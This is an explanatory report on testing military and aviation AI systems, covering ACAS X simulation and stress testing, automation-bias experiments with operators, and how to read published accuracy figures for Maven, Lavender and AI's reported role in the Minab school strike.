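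A good score on the same encounter model is weaker evidence after so much tuning, as it is on a shared set of test images. Eurocontrol provided a partly separate check by adapting the US model to more than 12 million flight hours of European radar data, mostly from 2015 and 2016. Where the recordings showed that a pilot had received a TCAS instruction, the analysts removed the instruction's effect on the flight path. Otherwise the simulated aircraft would have started to avoid each other before the system under test did anything.

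The ACAS X version for airliners issued about 60% fewer instructions to climb, descend or level off than the latest version of TCAS. It improved safety by 16% to 24% when pilots obeyed and by about 47% when one pilot did not. It did slightly worse between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system. It gave instructions in 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS, although this did not reduce safety in the simulations.

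Eurocontrol simulated 30 billion flight hours, about 2,500 for each hour of radar data. Such a simulation can recombine what the radars recorded, but it can't produce kinds of behaviour missing from the recordings. Eurocontrol did not model future traffic and recommended monitoring the system in service to make up for this.

Developers also flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests. Even with no failures, that many encounters could have shown only that the failure rate was below about 1%, and Katz and colleagues note that such tests are not meant to prove safety. They were mainly useful for checking the simulation, and engineers used the flight data to correct their models. The tests also exposed performance problems and let pilots comment on the alerts. In a later nine-month evaluation, crews flew with the system in ordinary US airspace, which led to changes in the traffic alerts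 and tracking software.

The results went to standards committees made up of regulators, manufacturers, pilots and controllers. RTCA, the US standards body, accepted ACAS X on 20 September 2018, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018). Regulators then had to approve the equipment, its installation in each type of aircraft and the procedures for using it. A targeting system could go through similar steps, but secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to rerun the simulations with their own tools, as two organisations did with Eurocontrol's encounters.

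### Importance sampling

Most simulated encounters are harmless, so random sampling wastes a lot of computing time. With importance sampling, testers simulate dangerous cases more often than they occur and then give each one less weight.

Suppose one friendly flight in 1,000 returns on a steep descent with a dead transponder, and a battery's software mistakes 10% of these flights for missiles. If the software makes no mistakes on other friendly flights, its false-alarm rate is one in 10,000. A simulation of 10,000 randomly chosen friendly flights would produce one false alarm on average, with a 37% chance of producing none.

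Testers could instead make half of the 10,000 flights silent and descending. They would then see about 500 false alarms. These flights are 500 times as common in the simulation as in reality, so each false alarm counts as 1/500. The estimate is

500 × (1/500) / 10,000 = 1 in 10,000.

Random sampling would need about 5.6 million flights to measure these false alarms as precisely.

But the other 5,000 simulated flights represent 99.9% of real traffic, so each has a weight of about two. A single false alarm among them would triple the estimate. Even with no false alarms, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.06% on the rate for ordinary flights, which is six times the estimated total. Importance sampling is therefore very efficient for failures that testers expect but poor for others.

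Espindle and colleagues reduced this problem by first running a million encounters without importance sampling to learn where near collisions occurred. They then drew 95% of their cases from encounters in which the aircraft would pass within 500 feet horizontally. Both methods gave about a 0.3% chance of a near collision per encounter without TCAS, but the estimate stabilized with far fewer cases under importance sampling.

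The weights come from the encounter model, so an error in the model causes an error in the estimate. If one flight in 100 actually has a dead transponder and descends steeply, the battery's estimated false-alarm rate is ten times too low. Simulating more flights would not correct this error, though it would make the estimate look more precise.

### Searching for likely failures

When testers don't know which conditions cause failures, they can use adaptive stress testing. A search program controls the random events in a simulation, such as sensor noise or a pilot's delay, and learns over many runs which choices lead to a failure.

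*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the set-up for ACAS X, with two or three aircraft in the same airspace. The program chooses the starting numbers for the simulator's random-number generators. Its score for each step is the logarithm of that step's probability, with an infinite penalty if the run ends without a near collision. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the run with the highest total score is the most probable path to a near collision.

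For a battery, one path to a false alarm might need a dead transponder (one flight in 1,000) and a descent straight towards the radar (one in 100). If these are independent, the path has a probability of one in 100,000. Another path might need three independent faults, each with a probability of one in 100, so its probability is one in a million. The program would rank the first path higher, and engineers would probably want to fix it first.

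The search produces a list of plausible accidents but doesn't estimate the total failure rate. If it finds nothing, the system may be safe or the program may have searched badly. The search also can't find failures whose causes are missing from the simulator. For example, no search could have reproduced the false Soviet missile warning of 1983 in a simulator that didn't model sunlight reflecting off clouds.

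Mathematical proof can rule out some failures, even in a neural network. Katz and colleagues give the example of a network that replaces the ACAS X table. Engineers can check that the network always advises an upward manoeuvre when the other aircraft is below and both are flying level.

### What a desert exercise revealed

Live trials can reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate. The US Army held Project Convergence Capstone 6 at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert from 20 to 29 July 2026. Nearly 10,000 troops took part, and temperatures reached 50.5°C, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* (2026).

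According to a summary by Minval, an Azerbaijani news site, the Wall Street Journal reported that servers overheated and batteries ran down and would not recharge. Soldiers wrapped wet T-shirts around antennas to cool them. Operators lost control of some drones in strong wind, and other drones lost their connection behind mountain ridges.

DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026), based on four days at the exercise, gives more detail on individual drones. The Bolt-M, an attack drone made by Anduril, overheated if it stayed in the air too long while searching for targets. Dust stuck to camera lenses. Jamming by the opposing force interfered with the video until operators flew higher. Anduril acknowledged the overheating and said it was working on the hardware, software and procedures.

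The Army expected the heat. Lt. Gen. Michael McCurry, who oversaw the experiment, had told Breaking Defense (2026) beforehand that 106°F (41°C) brought "a whole new aspect" to electronics and communications. The Army learned which equipment would struggle and which would not. The Perimeter 8, a water-cooled drone, worked day and night, and a Shadow drone kept its connection despite jamming.

Heat, dust and jamming can change a detector's error rate even if its software works perfectly. A drone that overheats and has to land early gets fewer looks at each truck, and a dusty lens makes trucks harder to tell from launchers. Flying higher to escape jamming changes the sensor angle. A test on clear images from a cool drone would miss these effects, but testers who know about them can add them to the simulator and to the list of factors.

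Soldiers told DefenseScoop that they identified targets themselves from the video, so the exercise did not measure how accurately AI identifies targets. The drones' short flights are poor evidence of their true range, because the drones shared the airspace with other aircraft and had limited windows to launch. Some operators had little training and the makers' staff could not enter the training area, which made it hard to tell a malfunction from an operator's mistake.

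Army evaluators tried to separate such causes by comparing soldiers' reports with digital logs from the equipment. They focused on a new command network, which military leaders judged effective, according to Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026). U.S. Army's *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (2026) reports that the exercise also included simulated units, which sent messages over the network so that staff could increase traffic without bringing more troops.

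### When the enemy chooses the conditions

Brigadier Karen Peek, a British commander at Fort Irwin, said that an opposing force free to act as it wished was more demanding than a scripted simulation. Such a force also makes the test statistics less reliable.

Suppose a system detects 99% of launchers in 19 of 20 equally common conditions and 20% in the other. Its average detection rate is about 95%. If the enemy discovers the weak condition and can create it at will, the rate falls to 20%. No fixed weights for the 20 conditions would have predicted this, because the enemy's choice depends on the system's weaknesses and changes when developers fix them.

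For conditions that an enemy can control, testers should report the worst result as well as the average. They can also ask a team to try to deceive the system, and record how much time, money and inside knowledge the team had. If the team makes 300 attempts and all of them fail, the zero-failure formula does not apply, because the attempts are not a random sample of what an enemy will do. The result shows only that this team could not defeat this version of the system with those resources.

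Friendly aircraft and civilian trucks do not usually try to deceive anyone, so an encounter model built from recorded traffic is more useful for estimating false alarms than misses. A force could simulate millions of friendly flights returning to base past a battery. But an enemy can cause false alarms too, for example by jamming transponders or sending drones in among returning jets. Civilians also change their routes in wartime, so peacetime recordings may be misleading.

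### What normal testing cannot cover

Some analysts doubt that statistical sampling can work for autonomous systems even without an enemy. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues wrote *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (2018) for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the US government. They argue that there are too many possible combinations of inputs, stored data, missions and actions to test even a representative sample. Designed experiments can't guarantee adequate coverage either, because a small change in the input may produce a very different decision. And nobody knows how often each situation will arise, so testers have no distribution to sample from. Another abstract from the institute concludes that the normal sequence of diagnostic, operational and acceptance tests cannot cover every decision such a system could face.

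Collision avoidance shows that the objection does not apply everywhere. Engineers learned the distribution of aircraft encounters from millions of hours of radar data. The problem also involved unusually few variables. The ACAS X table for vertical manoeuvres uses only five, such as the difference in altitude and the time left, whereas an image classifier may receive a million pixels. Sparrow and colleagues themselves exempt simple systems such as anti-lock brakes. A battery that classifies tracks by speed, height and direction is closer to ACAS X than a drone that plans its own search and picks targets from video.

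For the harder systems, they recommend searching for problem areas and recording what happens inside the software. If a drone attacks a bus, the logs should show whether the software misclassified the bus as a launcher or correctly identified it and attacked anyway, because the two faults need different repairs. Developers should then assemble all the evidence, from both analysis and tests, into an argument that the system is dependable, as the military already does for explosives.

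The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) proposes similar remedies. It recommends breaking a mission into smaller tasks and testing them repeatedly as the system develops, using both real equipment and simulation. Its other suggested methods include adversarial testing, automated searches for unusual cases and boundaries where behaviour changes, and certification for particular tasks. The guidebook also warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too vague to test. Testers cannot measure performance against a requirement such as "avoid civilian vehicles" until someone specifies the vehicles, the conditions and the acceptable false-alarm rate.

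The guidebook also includes runtime assurance, in which a simpler monitor checks the system during use and intervenes when the system leaves safe limits. A monitor could block a drone from attacking when its camera is too dusty or its position is uncertain. The classifier then has to be reliable in fewer conditions, but testers have to check that the monitor recognises the conditions in which it should block an attack. They should also count as a miss every real target that the monitor stops the drone from attacking.

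## How to test operators and machine together

Many forces treat an operator's approval as a safeguard against the machine's errors. According to *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, the US autonomy directive excludes tools that only recommend targets, on the presumption that such tools preserve human judgment. Testers can check that presumption the way they check software, by giving operators cases with known answers and counting the errors. Until they have done this, anyone writing a safety case should assume that the operator approves every alert.

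### The joint error rate

If nobody can fire without an alert from the machine, then

wrongful strikes = machine's false alarms × chance that the operator accepts a false alarm.

Operators also reject some correct alerts, so the joint detection rate is the machine's detection rate times the share of correct alerts they approve.

In the earlier example of a battery over Iraq, there were 4,000 harmless tracks for every missile, and the system raised on average 0.99 correct alerts and 4 false ones per missile. If the operators reject 2% of the correct alerts, 0.97 per missile remain.

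| Share of false alarms that operators reject | False alarms approved per missile | Share of approved alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 20% |
| 50% | 2 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.4 | 71% |
| 99% | 0.04 | 96% |
| 99.75% | 0.01 | 99% |

A crew that rejects 90% of false alarms would still approve three or four shots at harmless aircraft for every nine real missiles. For 99% of approved alerts to be correct, the crew can approve only about one false alarm in 400. To show this with 95% confidence, crews would have to reject about 1,220 independent false alarms in a row. If developers first cut the software's false-alarm rate to a tenth, the crew could approve one in 41, and 121 rejections in a row would be enough.

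How often operators accept false alarms and how often they reject correct alerts both depend on the machine. People who trust it too much accept more of its false alarms (automation bias). People who have heard too many false alarms may respond late to a real alarm or ignore it, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. If this effect led the battery's crew to reject 20% of correct alerts instead of 2%, the joint detection rate would fall from 97% to 79%.

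### How reliable an aid must be to help

In a 2007 review of 20 studies, the psychologists Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon found that imperfect automated aids helped people more as the aids became more reliable. With aids less than about 70% reliable, people generally did worse than with no aid. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley later tested aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time, and only the two more reliable aids helped.

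People get less help from even a good automated aid than it could give them. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* tested people with an aid that, under the standard model, would be right about 93% of the time if half the cases contained a signal. The aid also showed a level of certainty for its answers. People combined those answers with their own judgement so poorly that their performance was close to that of the least efficient method the researchers had modelled. They also used the aid's information less efficiently than pairs of people used each other's.

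The 70% figure is not useful as an approval standard for targeting because it is a share of all answers, taken from laboratory tasks in which real signals are usually common. An operator who sees only the battery's alerts is using an aid that is wrong four times in five.

### Whether false alarms make people ignore real ones

The best field evidence on the cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic control, where software warns controllers that two aircraft are about to come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five facilities. They worked out whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course and how long that took.

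Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. At facilities with a higher share of false alerts, controllers were no more likely to ignore true alerts or respond to them late, and aircraft did not lose safe separation more often. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

That last finding probably explains much of the result. The controllers were already watching the aircraft and could see a conflict develop, so they didn't depend on the alarm. By contrast, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw only a symbol on a screen and had about a minute to decide. Five facilities are also too few to rule out a moderate effect, since they may differ in traffic and staffing as well as in false alerts.

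Other control centres have had far more false alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that 313 of 315 conflict alerts in a West African system over 11 months were false. Two true alerts are too few to measure how reliably controllers there respond to them.

Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisance alerts at US centres handling traffic between airports. They based this partly on how often and when controllers responded, so a needed alert that a controller ignored can look like a nuisance alert. Testers who want to detect the cry-wolf effect have to establish whether each alert was true without relying on the operator's response.

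### How often people accept wrong advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants practised telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, then identified ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answer.

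Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. A little familiarity may therefore be riskier than none, although these figures include changes for the better as well as for the worse. Many participants had good reason to take advice, since they got only 53% of the practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing.

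Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference. The researchers first reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. Participants then saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

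When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58% of cases in a laboratory experiment with 135 people and in 67% of cases in an online experiment with 423. In those rounds, accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online. The robot had told all participants that it could be wrong. Its humanlike manner made little difference, since people still reversed their identification 65% of the time with a plain machine that displayed its answers as text.

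Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military procedure and that future studies should use trained personnel. Professional experience helps, though perhaps not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly.

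### Experiments with military personnel

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in an estimated 8% of cases, compared with 18% for the comparison group. These estimates adjust for differences such as practice scores and background in AI. The study suggests that military training may explain the gap, but it can't prove this, and the two surveys were three years apart.

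The joint formula requires the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that became the final answer. The 8% counts only cadets who switched to a wrong answer, and leaves out those who had already made the same mistake before the AI gave its opinion. Cadets got 23% of the practice aircraft wrong. If they did equally badly in the test and nobody changed an answer that the AI agreed with, the share was about 31%.

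The study also reports that cadets "rejected" correct advice in 44% of trials, about the same as the public. This is poor evidence that cadets distrust algorithms, because the figure probably includes many trials in which the cadet's first answer was already right. The total number of trials matches the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those without disagreement.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing" as when they read that testing was still under way. The advice was right or wrong at random in both cases, so the description also made them more willing to accept errors. Kahn and colleagues see the difference as well-calibrated trust, which is reasonable given what the cadets knew. An announcement that a targeting system has passed its trials could also make crews more willing to accept its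 errors, so crews in an operator trial should read the same description they will read in service.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested Israeli personnel on a close replica of a real targeting tool, in two experiments with 2,015 participants. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of aversion to the algorithm, the opposite of automation bias, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky, who co-authored the study, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved more strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the tool. Giving them more detailed information closed the gap. He warns against drawing too much from one study.

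This comparison doesn't show how many wrong recommendations the participants would approve. A crew can trust a machine less than it trusts an analyst and still accept most of the machine's false alarms. If extra detail makes people more likely to approve both correct and incorrect recommendations, it will increase wrongful strikes. Also, no one's life depended on the answers, and people may behave differently in a campaign like the one in Gaza, where some checks reportedly took 20 seconds.

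In an Australian experiment, trainee officers controlled a simulated remote weapon and decided whether to shoot people in video clips. On-screen labels, supposedly from an AI, were correct, wrong or absent. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues found no significant effect of the labels, either among 54 participants who saw clear video or among 27 others who saw blurred video.

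The second group was too small to rule out a large effect. In one set of blurred clips, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 87% with a wrong label and 70% with none, but even this difference was not statistically significant. The trainees also made many mistakes without any help from the machine. With clear video and a wrong label, they made the right decision about a man in military clothing 94% of the time when he held a rifle. When he held an unusually shaped camera, they were right only 32% of the time, so they shot him in about two cases out of three. Correct labels did not noticeably improve the results with clear video.

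Asking operators about their trust in a machine can't replace counting the false alarms they accept, because people who defer to a machine may not notice that they do. Some studies of military personnel ask about trust without measuring errors. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at two US war colleges about what makes them trust AI in strategic decisions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military cadets with robot or human advisers, nobody advised by the robot mentioned following it blindly.

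The results range from strong deference to aversion, and a likely reason is that some studies made it easier for people to judge the evidence themselves. Holbrook's participants could not look at the missing symbol again, whereas the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide and the Australian trainees could watch the person on screen. Crews with little evidence beyond the machine's own output are more like Holbrook's participants.

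### Why the operator may not be an independent check

Multiplying the machine's false-alarm rate by the operator's usual error rate gives the joint rate only if their errors are independent, which they seldom are when both use the same picture.

Suppose a detector examines a million harmless trucks, of which 1% are tankers that look like launchers. It wrongly flags 10% of the tankers and 0.01% of the other trucks. An operator who sees the same images mistakes 60% of the tankers and 1% of the other trucks for launchers.

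| | Tankers | Other trucks | All trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| False alarms by the machine | 1,000 | 99 | 1,099 |
| False alarms that the operator accepts | 600 | 1 | 601 |

The operator would be wrong only 1.6% of the time if tested on randomly chosen trucks. Applying that rate to the machine's 1,099 false alarms predicts about 17 wrongful strikes. The true number is 601, about 35 times as many, because the machine passes on mainly trucks that the operator also mistakes for targets. Testers must therefore measure how often the operator accepts false alarms raised by this machine.

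A second operator at the same screen would add little, for the same reason. Agreement can even do harm by making people more confident. In Holbrook's experiments, participants who kept their answer after the robot agreed became about 16 percentage points more confident, even though the robot agreed at random.

One remedy for overtrust is to make operators record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Holbrook and colleagues mention an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that forced people to think analytically reduced overtrust. But participants in their own study also answered first, and most still deferred to the machine. In real use, operators usually see the machine's label first and may never form a separate view.

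A better remedy is evidence the machine has not processed, such as readings from a different sensor, a current list of friendly flights or a call to someone who can see the truck.

### How to run the trial

Shoker and Dorsey argue in *Testing the Limits* that testers should evaluate the model together with its data, interface, operators, command structure and pace of work, because a model that does well on a fixed benchmark may do badly in a rushed targeting cell. *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (Washington Technology, March 2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI tools affect their users. A former senior official suggested that the urgency of deployment might be the reason.

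The participants should be ordinary crews who will use the system, including recently trained ones, not the developer's staff or a hand-picked team. They should have the same displays, procedures and outside contacts they will have in service. If data links often fail in the field, some should fail without warning in the trial.

The trial must also run at a realistic pace. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using the Maven targeting software needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. If those 20 people did nothing but check targets, and the Pentagon reached its aim of 1,000 targets an hour, they would have 72 seconds for each check. A trial that allows ten minutes per check would provide little evidence of how such a cell would perform.

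Some test sessions should take place late in a long shift or at night. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested people on undersea threat detection with and without software that pointed out possible targets. The software did not improve their performance when they were alert. Fatigue did not reduce detection with the software, but it made people more confident in their false alarms. A tired crew may therefore be less likely to ask for a second opinion on a false alarm.

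Testers then plant false alarms among the correct alerts, at about the rate expected in use. Suppose one alert in 100 will be false and a crew handles 300 alerts in a ten-hour shift. Each crew gets three false alarms, so 100 crews working one shift each get 300 in total. If the crews accept 30 of these false alarms, the estimated acceptance rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 14%.

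Putting all 300 false alarms into ten shifts would cost a tenth as much, but one alert in ten would be false and crews would soon become suspicious. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found that people make more automation-bias errors when an aid is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The cheaper trial would therefore probably make operators look better than they are. For a battery that gets few alerts of any kind, the trial also has to include realistic quiet hours between them.

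The first false alarm after a long run of correct alerts should be counted separately, because it can surprise a crew only once. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the first failure by following a run of correct automation with either wrong advice or missing advice. A trial should include both, since an operator who has stopped watching may overlook a threat that the machine misses. Testers should not tell the crew which answers were right until the session is over, because crews in combat may never find out.

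Some of the same cases should go to crews without the machine's advice. If these crews mistake 30% of the planted tankers for launchers and crews with the advice mistake 50%, the machine's influence accounts for 20 percentage points and the difficulty of the images for the other 30. Better training against automation bias could remove only the 20 points. The tests must run on equipment that cannot fire or send alerts to other units, as the false attack on NORAD's screens in 1979 showed.

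For every alert, the log should record whether the crew accepted it, rejected it or asked for more information, how long they took, and which sources they opened. Response time alone can mislead. Shoker and Dorsey describe a Pentagon claim that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise, and object that saving time does not necessarily improve accuracy. If crews approve false alarms faster than anyone could open the second source, they are not using that source.

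Results should also show the spread between crews. An average acceptance rate of 10% could mean that every crew accepts about one false alarm in ten, or that 90 crews accept 2% and the other ten accept 82%. Three false alarms per crew are too few to identify those ten with confidence, so testers can bring back the crews that accepted two or three and give them more shifts with new cases.

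## How to read the accuracy figures published for AI targeting tools

Officials, journalists and researchers have published a few accuracy figures for AI targeting tools, usually as a single percentage. Six questions help readers decide how much to trust such a figure.

1. What does the percentage count? The unit may be an image, a vehicle, an alert or a mission, and the figure may be a detection rate, a precision or a share of all answers.
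2. Which harmless objects did the test include? If it had none, nobody can work out a false-alarm rate.
3. How many independent cases does the figure rest on?
4. Who decided the right answers, and from what evidence?
5. How old were the data?
6. In which conditions did the testers get the figure, and do they match the conditions of use?

### The Air Force trial disclosed in 2021

In December 2021 Defense One reported an account of an experimental target-recognition program by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer. Simpson said the software first worked with data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor that looked almost straight down at several missiles. The software was right perhaps 25% of the time, but its confidence in its answers was 90%. Simpson blamed the training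 data.

A confidence score is the software's own estimate, not a test result. The battery in the earlier example should fire only when the probability of a real missile exceeds 63%. A score of 90% would clear that threshold every time, but three in four shots would be wrong.

Simpson described the test conditions well but left most of the other questions unanswered. The account doesn't give the number of images or mention harmless objects, so the 25% can't be converted into a false-alarm rate. The Air Force does not appear to have released more about the trial since. Public data now show the same weakness. In the radar tests by Liu and colleagues, the best accuracy fell from 96% to 43% when the radar looked down at a different angle.

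### Maven against human analysts

Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting program, began in 2017 with software that searched drone video for objects. The current Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in one interface. It also classifies targets and recommends weapons, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026).

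The best-known figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. As Air Force Times summarises them, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather, such as snow, its accuracy fell below 30%.

"Correctly identified" could mean at least three things.

| If the 60% is | Then Maven | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
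| A detection rate | misses 40 of every 100 real targets | how many harmless objects it flags |
| A precision | is wrong in 40 of every 100 alerts | how many real targets it misses |
| A share of all answers | errs on 40 of every 100 objects | how the errors divide between misses and false alarms |

The overall figure also depends on how many of the test images showed bad weather. Suppose Maven scored 30% on images with snow. To average 60% overall, it must have scored about 63% on the other images if a tenth showed snow, or 75% if a third did. A unit in an Arctic winter should expect 30% in either case. Air Force Times gives no human score for bad weather, so the gap between people and Maven might be wider or narrower in those conditions.

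The precision of these figures also depends on the number of images. If Maven and the analysts had each judged only 50 images, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 45% to 74% for Maven and 71% to 93% for the analysts. With several thousand images, both intervals would be narrow.

Even a precise comparison would not show whether analysts work better with Maven than without it. Wickens and Dixon found in a review that people generally did worse with an aid less than about 70% reliable than with no aid, so a 60% tool could lower the accuracy of analysts who score 84% on their own. Maven's main attraction is speed, so a fair trial would have to give analysts with and without it the same number of targets and the same time.

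Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. The article presents the Maven data as confirmation, but Matviyuk was describing the detection rate of different software against an enemy who hides, so any agreement between the two figures is coincidental.

The Pentagon does not seem to have published a newer comparison, although its use of Maven has grown. After US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said that machine learning had helped to identify them. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, calls this the first such US statement about individual strikes. The software has also changed. Shoker and Dorsey write that the US used large language models to identify and prioritise targets in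 Iran, and that the military has adopted these models much faster than anyone can test them for such work. The 60% figure describes an older image-recognition system, so it is weak evidence of how well or badly the current one performs.

### Lavender's 10%

Lavender is an Israeli system that scores residents of Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers said that staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names and found about 90% correct, and that the army then approved wide use of the list.

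The 10% error rate is the share of alerts that are wrong, or one minus precision. At that rate, a list of 37,000 names would include 3,700 people wrongly marked. If the rate came from a sample of 300 names with 30 errors, the 95% confidence interval would be about 7% to 14%, or roughly 2,500 to 5,200 people wrongly marked.

The false-alarm rate would look far smaller than the share of wrong names on the list. Gaza had about 2.2 million inhabitants, and Abraham's sources said that the system scored nearly all of them. Marking 3,700 harmless people would therefore be a false-alarm rate of about 0.17%. A supplier could advertise that the system clears 99.8% of innocent people even though one name in ten on the list would be wrong.

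The 10% also applies only to the threshold in use when staff drew the sample. Abraham's sources said that lowering the threshold brought in police officers and civil defence workers. Suppose a strict threshold gave 20,000 names with 5% errors, and a looser one gave 37,000 with 10%. The 17,000 added names would include 2,700 errors, or about 16%. That is more than three times the error rate of the original list, though the overall rate would only double.

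It is also unclear what counted as a correct name. The checkers looked for links to an armed group in the sample, but a person can have such links without being a lawful target. If the checkers relied on the same intercepted communications as the software, they probably repeated some of its mistakes, and the true error rate would be higher than the one they found.

The Israeli military disputes the role these accounts give to Lavender. In a 2024 statement quoted in Davis Vanguard's *Automated Warfare Raises Alarms Over AI-Driven Targeting in Gaza* (2025), it said that a person's presence in the database is not enough to identify him as an operative whom forces may attack. It described the tool as a supplement to intelligence officers' manual work. But one officer who used Lavender told The Guardian that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and had "zero added-value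 as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

Both accounts can be partly true, since written procedure may require a check that officers barely perform. If most officers approved names as this one did, the error rate among strikes would be close to the list's 10%. If they checked each name against independent evidence, it could be much lower. The number of wrong names the officers rejected would settle the question, but nobody has published it.

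Human Rights Watch concluded in 2024 that four Israeli digital tools, including Lavender, relied on "faulty data and inexact approximations". This criticizes the tools' inputs but does not provide a second error rate. The 10% error rate still comes from anonymous officers describing one sample at one stage of the war.

### The Minab strike

None of these percentages would have covered the error behind the US strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab on the first day of the war with Iran. Published death tolls range from 156 (Amnesty International) to 182 (Iranian state media). A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and a March Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175. Bloomberg's investigation put the number of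 children killed at 123 or more.

The most detailed explanation comes from the Los Angeles Times, as reported in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The analyst's 2019 note never reached commanders because the tool that held it had no link to the official target database, which still listed the school as an Iranian naval facility.

That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. An automated replacement is years late, and the US Government Accountability Office reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

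Two further checks might have caught the error. Target vetting, an optional procedure, tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, but it is unclear whether anyone used it for Minab. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for strikes on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises Bloomberg's investigation. The rules did not require such a review.

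### What is known about AI's part in it

Central Command used Maven to plan the campaign. Officials told Bloomberg that the school's site entered Maven under its old classification, along with other potential targets, and came out as a recommended target for the first day. They also said some staff had relied too much on the software. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since reportedly changed the system to re-examine the intelligence behind each target and flag inconsistencies.

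The role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, is much less clear. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes language models in Maven as scanning and summarising documents. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helped to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets, and that officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. US forces struck about that many targets, so some accounts may have confused what Maven did, what Claude did and what the military hit.

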